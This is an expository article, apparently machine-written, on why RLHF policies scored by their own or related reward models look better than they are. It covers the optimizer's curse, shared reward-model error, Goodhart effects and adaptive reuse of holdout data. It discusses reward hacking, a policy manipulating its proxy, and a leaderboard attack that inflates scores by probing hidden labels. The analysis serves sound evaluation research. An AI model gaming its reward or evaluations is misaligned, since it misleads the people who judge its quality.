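# Scoring RLHF policies with the reward model they were trained on, or with a related one

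## What is measured when a reward model scores a policy?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgements of its answers. People compare pairs of responses, a second model learns to predict their choices, and the language model then learns to produce responses that the second model scores highly. The language model is called the policy, meaning a rule that gives a probability to each possible response to a prompt. The second model is called the reward model, or in some papers the preference model. After training, the quickest way to find out how good the policy has become is to run the same reward model on the policy's responses to new prompts and average the scores. That average is hard to interpret because training has pushed the policy towards whatever this particular reward model scores highly.

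### From comparisons to a policy

*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang et al., 2020) describes an early full version of the method, which OpenAI used to train models to summarise Reddit posts. The researchers began with a model already trained on human-written summaries. Hired labellers read a post with two candidate summaries and picked the better one, and the released dataset holds 64,832 such comparisons. The researchers then took a copy of the model, added an output layer that returns a single number, and trained it to predict the labellers' picks.

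The training rests on the Bradley-Terry formula, a model of paired contests from 1952. Write r(x, y) for the score of response y to prompt x. The formula turns a difference in scores into a probability:

P(a person prefers y₂ to y₁) = σ(r(x, y₂) − r(x, y₁)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

A response that scores one point higher than another has a predicted 73% chance of winning the comparison, and a two-point lead raises that to 88%. Fitting the reward model adjusts its weights to make the choices people made as probable as possible. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) points out that the formula uses only differences between scores, so adding any constant to all the scores for a given prompt changes no predictions. The zero point is therefore a convention, and Stiennon and colleagues shifted their scores so that the human-written summaries averaged zero.

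With a reward model in hand, there are two common ways to optimise against it. Best-of-n leaves the language model's weights alone: it draws n responses to a prompt and keeps the one with the highest score. The procedure still amounts to a new policy, since it makes high-scoring responses more likely to come out. Reinforcement learning changes the weights, and its usual objective has a reward term and a penalty:

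maximise the average of r(x, y) − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

Here π is the policy in training, π₀ is the policy it started from, and β sets the strength of the penalty. KL divergence is the average, over responses drawn from π, of the logarithm of the ratio of π's probability for the response to π₀'s. It is zero when the two policies agree and grows as they differ more, and it is measured in nats when the logarithm is natural. Stiennon and colleagues say the penalty keeps the policy from collapsing onto one kind of answer and keeps its outputs near those the reward model was trained on. The exact solution to the objective multiplies each response's probability under π₀ by e^(r(x, y)/β) and rescales the results to sum to 1. A small β therefore lets modest differences in score produce very large differences in probability.

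KL divergence also puts best-of-n and reinforcement learning on the same scale. The usual formula for best-of-n is log n − (n−1)/n, which gives 0.64 nats for n = 4, 1.84 for n = 16 and 3.17 for n = 64. Many papers treated this formula as exact until Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that it is only an upper bound. In their counterexample, a model has two equally likely outputs, so the true divergence cannot exceed log 2, about 0.69 nats, while the formula grows without limit as n increases. The error is at most 2n(n−1)δ, where δ is the probability of the most likely response. If no response has a probability above one in a million, the formula for n = 16 is off by less than 0.0005 nats, so it is usually safe for long free-form text. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024)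 derives the same bound in a more general setting.

### Two averages over the same outputs

The reward model stands in for something else, the true reward, which is usually the judgement of the people whose preferences the project set out to serve. Write t(x, y) for it. A reward model in its role as the thing optimised against is the proxy. Now take a set of prompts and let the policy respond to them. Two averages over those same responses matter:

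true value V(π) = average of t(x, y)

own-model score S(π) = average of r(x, y)

The optimism of the score is the difference S(π) − V(π). The same definition applies to any evaluator, with that evaluator's scores in place of r.

Optimism is the average of r(x, y) − t(x, y) over the responses this policy produces, which is the reward model's average error on them. Developers normally check a reward model on held-out comparisons of responses from other policies, often the starting one. The reward model's errors may cancel out on those responses and still average to a large error on the optimised policy's responses, which are a different population. The effect of optimisation on the errors determines how large that average is and explains why it nearly always has the same sign.

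The difference between S and V is meaningful only if both are on the same scale, and Bradley-Terry scores have no natural zero. One remedy is to measure gains by subtracting the starting policy's average from each. Another is to use the win rate, the share of prompts on which an evaluator ranks the policy's response above a fixed baseline's. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the OpenAI paper on the InstructGPT models, reports human judgements as win rates. A win rate doesn't depend on where zero is, but it discards how much better the winning response was.

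The true reward t is visible only through noisy labels, and labellers disagree, so it matters whose judgement t is supposed to be. Two InstructGPT labellers judging the same pair agreed about 73% of the time. Reward models trained on some labellers' choices predicted those same labellers' choices with 72.4% accuracy and those of labellers left out of training with 69.6%.

### Evaluators, from near to far

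Several evaluators fall between the proxy and a panel of human raters, and they differ in how much they share with the proxy.

| Evaluator | In common with the proxy | Different from the proxy |
|---|---|---|
| The proxy itself | Everything | Nothing |
| Reward model with another fine-tuning seed | Preference labels, pretrained network | Random choices in fine-tuning |
| Reward model with another pretraining seed | Preference labels, architecture, pretraining corpus | Pretrained weights |
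| Reward model from a disjoint half of the data | Pretrained network, labelling instructions, pool of labellers | The individual comparisons |
| Larger reward model on the same data | Preference labels | Size and pretrained weights |
| LLM judge from another developer | Perhaps much of the public web text | Labels, network, training method |
| People | The judgements that the proxy imitates | No model at all |

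The four rows after the proxy are sibling reward models, which are trained separately but use the same data, the same pretrained network, or both. An LLM judge is a language model prompted or fine-tuned to grade responses.

Eisenstein and colleagues deliberately built reward models with several of these degrees of relatedness. They pretrained five copies of the T5 language model from scratch at each of three sizes, changing only the random seed, and fine-tuned each copy five times. This produced 25 reward models per task and size, any of which could score outputs selected by another. The main evaluator was a larger T5 model trained on the same preference data. Because its errors might correlate with those of the smaller models, they also used a prompted PaLM 2, a Google model that had not been trained on the preference labels. The disjoint-half design comes from Anthropic's *Training a Helpful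 and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022). They split their comparisons 50:50, trained a preference model on each half, optimised the policy against one and scored it with the other.

The table is ordered only roughly by distance between the two reward models. Training on a disjoint half of the data removes the labels they share but keeps the shared pretrained network, while using a new pretraining seed keeps the labels and changes the network. Which overlap does more harm can't be worked out from the definitions and has to be measured.

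### Three finite samples

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) describes ordinary overfitting as a special case of Goodhart's law, the rule that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. In overfitting, the target is a score on a finite sample. Scoring a policy with the reward model it was trained on involves three such samples, and a team can overuse each separately.

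The preference labels behind the reward model are the least visible of the three, since nobody looks at them when the score is computed. InstructGPT's reward model was trained on 33,000 prompts, with labellers ranking four to nine responses to each. Nine ranked responses yield 36 comparisons, which are strongly correlated. Shuffling all the comparisons into one pool made the reward model overfit in a single pass, and keeping each prompt's comparisons together in one training batch fixed this. Any errors the finished model learned from its particular sample of labels remain part of the rule it uses for every score.

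When people speak of held-out data, they usually mean the evaluation prompts. Fresh prompts guard against a policy that has memorised good answers to the training prompts, and InstructGPT's developers also split the prompts by user, so that no customer appeared in both sets. Neither precaution corrects errors in the labels, which here are the reward model's scores. Suppose a reward model agrees perfectly with its raters except that it adds half a point to every response longer than 300 words. The starting policy exceeds that length on 20% of prompts and the optimised policy on 50%. If the true gain, as judged by the raters, is 0.30 points, the gain measured by the reward model is 0.30 + 0.5 × (0.5 − 0.2) = 0.45. If the measured gain varies from prompt to prompt with a standard deviation of 1, the 95% confidence interval on 100 prompts runs from about 0.25 to 0.65, which includes the true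 gain. On 10,000 prompts it runs from about 0.43 to 0.47, which excludes it. The extra prompts make the estimate more precise without removing the bias, so a reader who takes the interval at face value is worse off than with the smaller sample.

The checkpoints, runs or settings that a team compares are also a sample, because the best of many noisy scores tends to be a lucky one. InstructGPT's developers chose among supervised models by reward-model score on the validation prompts. They also held a contest to find the prompt prefix that made plain GPT-3 perform best. Two of them spent an hour each on it, and the prefix with the highest reward-model score won.

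*Autorubric* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model using Gemini 3 Flash as the source of reward. The same judge then scored ten checkpoints on 81 validation prompts, and the paper reported the best of the ten, a rise from 0.756 to 0.795 with a nominal p-value of 0.032. The paper notes that this p-value doesn't account for the selection. Scoring the chosen checkpoint on separate test prompts would have fixed that problem, but the score would still have come from the judge used in training. When GPT-5.4-mini graded the responses instead, the gain was 0.023 and no longer statistically significant. This check also used newly generated responses, so the smaller gain can't be attributed to the change of judge alone.

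### Why the practice persists

Cost is the most obvious reason. The judge in that experiment cost about $12 for 50 training steps. Human evaluation of Meta's Llama 2 chat models at a single point in development took about 12,000 ratings, with three raters for each of roughly 4,000 prompts. Reinforcement learning already computes the proxy's score for every response, so plotting that score against training step requires no extra scoring, and no human panel can supply such a curve.

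*Llama 2* (2023) reports that its developers used their latest reward models to choose among candidate models at each iteration, "to save costs and increase iteration speed", and kept human evaluation for major versions. Three annotators rated a set of responses so that the team could check the reward models' calibration. The team also used a second reward model, trained on public datasets, to detect any drift away from human preference, and had seen none so far. When they used their own reward models to compare their progress against ChatGPT, they acknowledged that the scores might favour Llama 2. They repeated the comparison with GPT-4 as the judge, and Llama 2's lead was smaller. The helpfulness part of the comparison used 584 prompts, which gives a win rate near 50% a sampling error of about four percentage points either way. More prompts would have reduced that error but not any bias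 in the reward models towards Llama 2.

By 2026 the proxy is often an LLM judge with a rubric, a list of written criteria for a good response. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (Shan and Shao, 2026) formulates the reward as a weighted sum of the judge's scores on each criterion. In other systems the judge reads the whole rubric and returns one number. The training objective, including the KL penalty, stays the same, and so do the definitions of own-model score and optimism. However, the sample behind the proxy is now the judge's earlier training and one list of criteria out of the many that someone could have written, rather than a project's own preference labels. Shan and Shao therefore treat the exploitation of a rubric as overfitting to that single list.

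Some developers use a design between these two. *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), from Nvidia, replaces the Bradley-Terry model with a generative reward model, a large Qwen3 model trained on human preference data, which Nvidia expected to be harder to exploit. The reward model in *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) uses the same Qwen3 network and takes its preference data from the same collections. It reasons about two responses before scoring them. Scoring either policy with the other's reward model would at best mean using a model closely related to the one the policy was trained on.

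The same LLM judge can just as easily be used for both training and evaluation. *Judging the Judges* (Liu, Harrington and colleagues, 2026) trained policies on medical questions against five different judges, including GPT-4o mini, and then used GPT-4o mini to grade all of them on a health benchmark. The policy trained against GPT-4o mini scored 0.296 on a 1,000-prompt subset, below the 0.317 of a policy trained with DeepSeek-V3.1. Still, its score is the only one of the five that comes from the model it was optimised against, and the ranking alone doesn't show how much that added. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) found policies that scored highly with their training judge, but evaluation with a stronger judge revealed that they were reward hacking.

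Several 2026 papers therefore repeat their main comparison with another developer's model as judge. *LLM-as-a-Tutor* (2026) does so because its training judge and its evaluation judge are both language models, and its method keeps the highest average when DeepSeek-V4-Pro replaces GPT-5-mini. *Co-Evolving LLM Evaluators and Policies via DynamicRubric* (2026) has the cleanest version of this check. It keeps the prompts and generated responses fixed and changes only the judge, from DeepSeek-V4-Flash to GPT-4.1, so any difference between the two sets of scores comes from the judges.

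## Why does a score overstate quality once a policy is optimised against it?

A reward model's score for an optimised policy can be far too high even if the reward model has no general tendency to overrate. Suppose its errors average zero among good responses and among bad ones. Optimisation favours responses with high scores, and a response can score highly because it is good or because the reward model overrates it. The highest-scoring responses therefore include more overrated ones than a random sample would. Decision analysts explained this bias long before RLHF and showed how to calculate its size under simple assumptions.

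### The optimizer's curse

Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, considered a decision maker who estimates the values of several alternatives and picks the one with the highest estimate. Each estimate is unbiased, meaning that its average over many repetitions of the analysis would equal the alternative's true value. They proved that the winner's estimate should still be expected to exceed its true value. Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, gives a proof in two lines. Write v(i) for the true value of alternative i and e(i) for its estimate. Let c be the alternative with the highest estimate, which the decision maker chooses, and b the one that is really best. Then

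e(c) − v(c) ≥ e(c) − v(b) ≥ e(b) − v(b)

The first inequality holds because v(b) is at least as large as v(c), and the second because e(c) is at least as large as e(b). The true values alone determine b, so its estimate is unbiased and the right-hand side averages to zero over the errors in the estimates. The left-hand side, which is the decision maker's disappointment, must therefore average to at least zero. Its average is above zero if errors ever put another alternative's estimate ahead of b's.

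In best-of-n, the alternatives are the n responses to a prompt and the estimates are the reward model's scores. A trained reward model always gives the same response the same score, so repeating the analysis wouldn't change its errors as it might change a consultant's. But its errors vary between responses, so we can average over many prompts instead of repeating the analysis. The theorem then requires the errors to average zero among responses at each level of true reward.

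The size of the effect depends on the number of alternatives and how much they differ. If three alternatives are equally good and their estimates have independent normal errors, the expected disappointment is 0.85 standard deviations of the error. With four alternatives it is 1.03, and with ten it is 1.54. Real differences between the alternatives reduce the disappointment, because the best one is then chosen more often, but they reduce it by less than the 2006 paper reported. For true values of −1, 0 and 1, in units of the error's standard deviation, the paper gave an expected disappointment of 0.22. Smith and Winkler's *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* (2007) corrected this to 0.54, even though the decision maker picks the best alternative 73% of the time in that case.

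Errors shared by all the alternatives do less harm. A company comparing several plans to develop an oil field may overestimate the oil in the ground, but this raises its estimates for all the plans together, and its choice stays the same. Likewise, the arbitrary constant in Bradley-Terry scores doesn't affect which response wins.

### How much of a high score is error

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* gives a formula for the normal, or Gaussian, case. Let X be the true reward of a random response from the starting policy, Z the reward model's error on it, and X̂ = X + Z the score. If X and Z are independent and both normally distributed, the expected true reward of a response with score x̂ is

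E[X | X̂ = x̂] = E[X] + (x̂ − E[X] − E[Z]) · Var(X) / (Var(X) + Var(Z))

The fraction at the end is the slope of the regression line of true reward on score. That slope is the covariance of X and X̂ divided by the variance of X̂, and the covariance is Var(X) because the error is independent of the true reward. The formula also holds approximately if X is normal and the error has some other distribution within a narrow band.

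Suppose the true reward and the error both average zero and have equal variances. Responses with a score of 2 then have an average true reward of 1. A score of 2 can come from an exceptional response scored without error or from an ordinary one scored with a large positive error. Exceptional responses are rare, so many responses with that score are worse than it suggests. The scores are still unbiased for responses with a given true reward. For example, those with a true reward of 1 have an average score of 1.

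Smith and Winkler recommend a correction of this kind, which mixes each estimate with a prior expectation. The correction requires knowing the variance of the error, which nobody can learn from the reward model's own scores.

### Shared and private error

A second reward model seems to offer a way round the problem, since nobody has optimised the policy against it. Whether it helps depends on how much of its error it has in common with the first. Write the score of reward model j as

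r_j(x, y) = t(x, y) + s(x, y) + p_j(x, y)

Here t is the true reward, s is the shared error of the proxy and its sibling, and p_j is the private error of model j. The shared error includes consistent mistakes by labellers and weaknesses of a common pretrained network. The private error includes the effects of a model's own random seed. How the error divides between s and p_j depends on how closely the sibling is related to the proxy.

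In an invented example, all three parts are independent and normal with mean zero, and the true reward has a variance of 1, the shared error 0.6 and the private error 0.4. The scores then have a variance of 2 and a standard deviation of 1.41. The largest of 64 draws from a standard normal distribution averages about 2.34, so the responses chosen by best-of-64 have an average proxy score of 2.34 × 1.41, or about 3.31. The true reward accounts for half of the score's variance, so its average is half as large, about 1.66. The sibling's score contains the true reward and the shared error, which together account for 1.6 of the variance of 2, so its average is 0.8 × 3.31, or about 2.65.

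| n | Proxy's score | Sibling's score | True reward | Proxy's optimism | Drop from proxy to sibling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.46 | 1.16 | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.29 |
| 16 | 2.50 | 2.00 | 1.25 | 1.25 | 0.50 |
| 64 | 3.31 | 2.65 | 1.66 | 1.66 | 0.66 |

In every row, the drop from proxy to sibling is 40% of the optimism, which is the private error's share of the total error variance. A team that assumed the drop was all of the optimism would estimate the policy's value at 2.65, which is still 60% too high. The sibling's average would equal the true reward if all the error were private, and there would be no drop if all of it were shared.

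*From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) states the usual upper bound on the average of the largest of n draws, √(2 log n), in its analysis of best-of-n. For n = 64 this bound is 2.88. Using it instead of 2.34 would put the proxy's score at about 4.1.

Reinforcement learning produces gains in the same proportions. When all the quantities are jointly normal, the exact solution to the KL-penalised objective raises the average of each by its covariance with r, divided by β. The proxy's average score rises by 2/β, the sibling's by 1.6/β and the true reward by 1/β.

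The team could not have foreseen the problem from how well the two reward models agreed before optimisation. In this example the models' scores have a correlation of 0.8, so the models prefer the same response in about 80% of random pairs, but each agrees with the true reward in only 75%. Two related models can agree with each other more often than either agrees with people, because the errors they share count towards their agreement.

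The two models can also share all of their error. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin, 2026) surveyed 55 *Management Science* papers that estimated a model from data, used it to choose better decisions and reported the improvement. All but two calculated the improvement with a model, and 35 used the same model they had optimised against. Four trained a separate evaluation model on held-out data. Bastani and colleagues use a small example to show why this precaution can fail.

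In the example, a treatment has a strength between 0 and 1. The outcome rises in a straight line to a peak of 1 at a strength of 0.98, then drops in a straight line to 0 at full strength. An analyst fits a straight line through the origin, using unlimited noise-free data from randomly chosen strengths. The fit is very good, with a mean squared error of about 0.007. But the line is highest at full strength, where it predicts an outcome of 0.99 and the true outcome is 0. An evaluation model trained on separate data is the same line, so the private error is zero and the evaluation model also predicts 0.99.

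A more flexible model avoids this mistake but can introduce another. Flexible models need regularisation, a penalty that keeps them from fitting noise, and the penalty pulls their predictions towards zero where data are scarce. Two models trained with the same penalty are both pulled this way, even if their training data differ. Bastani and colleagues also simulated assigning refugees to cities, with employment outcomes constructed so that no assignment could do better than a random one. The standard evaluation still showed gains of around 60%, within the range of 22% to 75% reported in published studies of the real problem.

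### Why the true reward can fall

The slope in the Gaussian formula is positive and constant, so if the formula held, the true reward would keep rising with the proxy's score, though more slowly than the score itself. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* measured curves that rise and then fall, so something outside the formula must have caused the fall.

Correlation between the error and the true reward is not enough by itself to make the true reward rise and then fall under optimisation. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, allowed the two to be correlated while keeping them jointly normal. Let the true reward have variance a, the error variance b, and their covariance be c. If a is larger than b, selecting responses with scores above a high threshold m gives an average true reward of about m(a + c)/(a + b + 2c), which grows in proportion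 to m. If b is larger, a strongly negative covariance could make the slope negative, but because the relationship is linear, the true reward would then fall from the first step of optimisation.

Heavy-tailed errors can produce that shape. A distribution has a heavy tail if the probability of extreme values shrinks more slowly than any exponential function. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) analyses a case in which the true value is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1 and the error follows a power law. As the score threshold for selection increases, the average true value of the selected responses first rises and then drops sharply, back to what it was with no selection. A poor response needs a larger error to pass the threshold than a good one. Under a power law, errors that exceed a larger minimum also exceed it by more on average,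 so among the responses that pass, the worst ones tend to have the highest scores.

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) proved a more general version in *Catastrophic Goodhart*. If the error is independent of the true reward and has a sufficiently heavier tail, the average true reward returns to its starting level as the threshold rises. If the error has a light enough tail and the true reward has no upper limit, that average grows without limit.

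If errors in the score are independent of response quality, optimisation cannot push the average true reward below its starting level, however heavy the errors' tails. A response with a higher true reward needs less upward error to reach a given score, so any method that favours higher scores will favour it at least as much as a worse response. This applies to best-of-n and to the exact solution of the KL-penalised objective. If the average true reward falls below its starting level under either method, the error must therefore depend on the response's quality. El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct a severe case of this, in which the error averages zero and has the same variance at every level of true reward, but has a heavier tail where the true reward is lower. Under strict enough selection, the average true reward then falls without limit.

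Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in actual reward models. They had Llama 7B-chat generate 16,000 short responses and scored them with Starling 7B-alpha, an open reward model. The scores looked approximately normal. The researchers also searched for token strings that Starling would score unusually highly. The best string was so improbable under the language model that producing it 1% of the time would take about 13 nats of KL divergence, and doing so would raise the average score by only a few hundredths of a point. Light-tailed scores suggest but don't prove that the errors are light-tailed, and the test covered only two fairly small reward models. Still, the results make heavy tails a less likely explanation for the falls seen in practice.

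The other possible cause is that optimisation shifts the policy towards responses unlike those in the reward model's training data. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* uses length as its example. If longer answers were always better in the training data, the reward model may keep giving higher scores to longer answers even after extra length stops improving them. The straight-line model in Bastani and colleagues' example fails in the same way, since it is accurate almost everywhere but not at the strength chosen from its predictions.

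Manheim and Garrabrant's taxonomy of Goodhart's law, summarised in *Embedded Agency* (2019), separates these causes. Regressional Goodhart is the selection of noise that the Gaussian formula describes. Extremal Goodhart occurs when optimisation moves outside the range where the proxy and the goal went together, and *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* attributes the falling part of its curves mainly to this. Causal Goodhart occurs when the proxy rewards a feature that accompanies quality without producing it, such as length in answers that are long because they are informative. The paper expects this to look much like regressional Goodhart in experiments. Adversarial Goodhart requires a policy that actively manipulates its proxy, which the paper considered beyond the ability of the models it tested in 2022.

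The same paper analyses a procedure that repeatedly collects new labels on the current policy's responses and retrains the reward model. Under simplifying assumptions, this reduces the loss from extremal Goodhart but leaves the loss from regressional Goodhart unchanged.

### Keeping only what seems to improve

Developers also select among whole systems, as when they compare prompts or checkpoints. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, studied language models that rewrite their own instructions. In each generation, the model writes K new versions of its instruction. The loop tests them on n questions and keeps the best one if it beats the current version. The questions have known answers, so the scoring error comes only from their small number. Enough fresh questions would remove this error, but not a reward model's bias. In both cases, selecting the version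 with the highest score makes that score overstate its quality.

Hu and Tang divide the error in a candidate's measured gain into two parts. One is common to all candidates in a generation, because they face the same questions and the same current version. It is common to the candidates, whereas the shared error s is common to the evaluators. The other part is the candidate's own. Let τ² be the variance of the candidates' true effects and η² the variance of their own errors, and let κ be the average of the largest of K standard normal draws, which is 1.03 for K = 4. In an equivalent form, their formula is

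average overstatement of the best candidate's gain = κ · η² / √(τ² + η²) + average common error

On fresh questions the common error averages zero. With both variances set to 1 and K to 64, the overstatement is 1.66, as in the best-of-64 example. In a loop, η² is inversely proportional to the number of questions, n. Suppose the true effects have a standard deviation of 7 percentage points and η² is 0.05/n, values within the range Hu and Tang observed. With four candidates, the average overstatement is then 3.6 points on 16 questions and 0.3 points on 256.

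This formula applies to the best-looking candidate whether or not the loop keeps it. Keeping only candidates with an apparent gain makes the bias worse when most proposals do harm. Suppose a candidate's true effect is −e, where e is also the standard deviation of the measurement error. The error averages zero across all such candidates, but the loop accepts one only if its error exceeds +e. This happens about 16% of the time, and the errors of the accepted candidates average 1.53e. Their logged gains therefore average about half of e, although each change made the system worse by e.

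In Hu and Tang's experiments with Qwen models, most proposed changes were harmful. The first rewrite of a one-sentence instruction often helped, but after that only 4% to 39% of rewrites improved on the current version, depending on the setting. To predict how much the scores of accepted changes were overstated, they combined the model with estimates of the true effects from a pilot study. With 16 questions, the predicted overstatement for changes accepted in the first generation averaged 9.0 points, and the observed overstatement averaged 9.1, though predictions for individual settings were off by several points. When Qwen3.5-4B started from an instruction that was already good, the measured gains in loops with 16 questions were 12.5 points on one task and 14.1 on another. On 600 held-out questions, accuracy fell by 2.2 points on the first task and did not change on the second.

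The same pattern appeared in GEPA, a widely used program for optimising prompts. With 16 validation questions on a question-classification task, its validation score rose by 38.8 points while held-out accuracy rose by 19.2. On grade-school mathematics, the validation score rose by 6.2 points while held-out accuracy fell by 0.9.

The formula assumes new questions in every generation, but most loops reuse one set. If the current version won partly by luck, its score on those questions is inflated, and a challenger has to beat that inflated score. This may explain why, with 16 questions, changes accepted against a previously selected version overstated their gains by 5.2 points, less than the 9.7 points the formula implied. The inflation still built up over a run. In the preregistered experiments, the final score exceeded held-out accuracy by 13 to 20 points with 16 reused questions, and by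 1 to 5 points with 256.

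## How often can one holdout set be reused before its answers mislead?

The self-improvement loops that Hu and Tang studied overstated their gains partly because they tested every new candidate on the same few questions. This is an example of adaptive reuse, in which an analyst lets the answer to one query influence the next query to the same data. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis*, started a general theory of how many such queries can be answered correctly from one data set.

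### Fixed and adaptive queries

The theory assumes a holdout set of n examples drawn independently from a population. A query is a function φ that gives each example a value between 0 and 1, and the analyst wants to know φ's average over the population. The obvious estimate is its average over the holdout set. For example, if the examples are labelled comparisons, φ might be 1 when a reward model picks the response that the person preferred and 0 otherwise. The population average of φ is then the reward model's accuracy.

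Suppose the analyst writes down all k queries before seeing any answers. Hoeffding's inequality then gives

P(at least one of the k averages is off by more than τ) ≤ 2k · e^(−2τ²n)

For 1,000 queries, an error of at most 0.05 and 95% confidence, this requires about 2,120 examples. A million queries would require only about 3,500, because the number of examples needed grows with the logarithm of the number of queries.

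The argument no longer holds once queries depend on earlier answers. Any sample gives misleading answers to a few of the many possible queries, and earlier answers help the analyst find those queries, even unintentionally. When k queries are answered with plain averages over a sample of size n, the error is proportional to √(log k / n) if the queries are fixed in advance, but can be at least proportional to √(k/n) if they are adaptive (Smith, 2017, *Information, Privacy and Stability in Adaptive Data Analysis*).

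A simple attack can make random guesses score well on a reused holdout set. Suppose the set has 1,000 comparisons with hidden labels, and anyone may submit a full set of predictions and learn what share is right. An attacker submits many sets of random guesses. Each set gets 500 right on average, typically about 13 more or fewer. The attacker keeps the sets that scored above half and flips every answer in those that scored below. Each set is now right on about 51.3% of these comparisons, and a majority vote across the sets combines their small advantages, scoring about 60% with 100 sets and about 79% with 1,000.

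Picking the best of the 1,000 sets would have given the attacker a score of only about 55%. The rest of the inflation comes from one final query that uses all the earlier answers. Zheng (2015), in *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard*, simulated the attack on 1,000 labels, and the score rose from 0.5 to 0.8 within 1,000 submissions. Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, ran a version with 12,000 hidden labels and used 4,000 of them for the leaderboard. The final submission did no better than chance on the other 8,000.

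One safe remedy is to use each example for only one query. The analyst splits the holdout set into k parts and answers each query from a different part. For the 1,000 queries above, this takes 1,000 × 2,120, or about 2.1 million, examples.

### Why noise makes reuse safer

The alternative is to keep using the whole set but reveal less about it. Dwork and colleagues borrowed a tool for this from research on privacy. A randomised procedure M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for any two data sets S and S′ that differ in one example and any set E of possible outputs,

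P(M(S) ∈ E) ≤ e^ε · P(M(S′) ∈ E) + δ

Differential privacy was meant to protect the person behind each record. It also helps keep results from a reused holdout set valid, because it limits how much any one example can influence the analyst's next query.

The reason is clearest when δ is zero and the procedure outputs a query φ. Replacing one example in the sample with a fresh one from the population then changes the probability of choosing any particular φ by a factor of at most e^ε. The average value of φ on an example in the sample is therefore at most e^ε times its average value on a fresh one. So the sample average overstates the population average by at most e^ε − 1 in expectation, which is about 0.05 when ε is 0.05.

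A bound on the average error doesn't give confidence intervals. *A New Analysis of Differential Privacy's Generalization Guarantees* (Jung, Ligett and colleagues, 2019) derives them with a thought experiment. Suppose that, after the last answer, we redraw the data set from all those that could have produced the same questions and answers, weighting each by its probability given them. The redrawn set has the same joint distribution with the questions and answers as the original set did. Since the answers are close to the original set's averages, they must be close to the redrawn set's averages too. This is only possible if they are close to the mean of those averages over all such data sets, and differential privacy keeps that mean close to the population average.

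Privacy also survives any further processing, so the analyst may use the answers in any way to choose the next query. It weakens only gradually with repetition, since k private answers together have an ε about √k times that of one. Plain averages aren't private, but adding random noise makes them so. Smith explains that normal noise with a standard deviation of about k^(1/4)/√n keeps the total error to about that size. The number of examples needed then grows with √k, whereas with splitting it grows slightly faster than k.

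In the 1,000-query case, Jung and colleagues' bound requires about 1.1 million examples, with noise of about 0.004 added to each answer. That is half as many examples as splitting requires and about 500 times as many as fixed queries require.

### Thresholdout

Analysts often have a training set that they can explore freely and a holdout set for checking what they find. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) presents an algorithm for this situation called Thresholdout. It saves the holdout set's information for queries that overfit the training set. It takes a threshold T, a noise scale σ and a budget B, and draws all its noise from the Laplace distribution, which is symmetric with exponential tails.

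1. Add noise of scale 2σ to T to obtain a working threshold.
2. For each query, compute its average on the training set and on the holdout set.
3. Add fresh noise of scale 4σ to the working threshold, and compare the result with the absolute difference between the two averages.
4. If the difference is no larger, return the training average. The analyst learns only that the two sets roughly agree.
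5. If the difference is larger, return the holdout average plus noise of scale σ, reduce B by one and draw new noise for the working threshold.
6. Stop answering when B reaches zero.

Theorem 25 in the paper gives the guarantee. For m adaptive queries, set T = 3τ/4 and σ = τ/(96 ln(4m/β)). With probability at least 1 − β, every answer is within τ of the population average, for as long as fewer than B queries have had a training average more than τ/2 from the truth. The holdout set must have at least min(n₀, n₁) examples, where

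n₀ = max(16B/(στ), 64 ln(12m/β)/τ²)

n₁ = 640 · √(B ln(16m/(τβ))) / (στ)

Ignoring constants and a slowly growing factor, the required holdout size is ln(m/β)/τ² times the smaller of B and √B. The first factor is the size needed for queries fixed in advance, so under the theorem, the extra data needed for reuse depends mainly on how often the analyst overfits.

But the constants are very large. For 1,000 queries, an error of 0.05, 95% confidence and a budget of 10, σ is about 0.000046, n₀ is 69 million and n₁ is 3.5 billion. The theorem therefore requires 69 million holdout examples, about 33,000 times as many as fixed queries need and 33 times as many as splitting needs. The proof allows only an eighth of τ for sampling error. It also keeps the noise so small that none of the thousands of draws is likely to matter, and hiding one example's influence with so little noise takes a very large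 sample.

Dwork and colleagues didn't intend these constants for direct use, and their experiment used far fewer examples. They generated 10,000 training and 10,000 holdout examples with 10,000 random attributes, none of them related to the label. An analyst who checked attributes against an ordinary holdout set and then combined 500 of them got a classifier that appeared 63% accurate on that set. With Thresholdout and a threshold of 0.04, the reported accuracy stayed within about 4 percentage points of the true 50%.

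*Guaranteed Validity for Empirical Approaches to Adaptive Data Analysis* (Rogers, Srebro and colleagues, 2019) later proved a bound for Thresholdout with tighter constants. It requires about 2.3 million examples in the same case, 30 times fewer than before, but assumes the most favourable noise level and a threshold of zero, which would use up the budget almost at once. Splitting would still need slightly fewer examples.

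Instead of relying on fixed worst-case bounds, Guess and Check lets any heuristic guess an answer and a confidence interval from one part of the data, then tests the guess on a separate holdout set. Only failed tests reveal much about the holdout set, so later intervals widen mainly after failures. In simulations where a few of the queries were adaptive, the method beat data splitting once there were about 2,000 examples. Its intervals are valid however the analyst chooses queries, but they are narrow only if most of the guesses are right.

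### The n² limit

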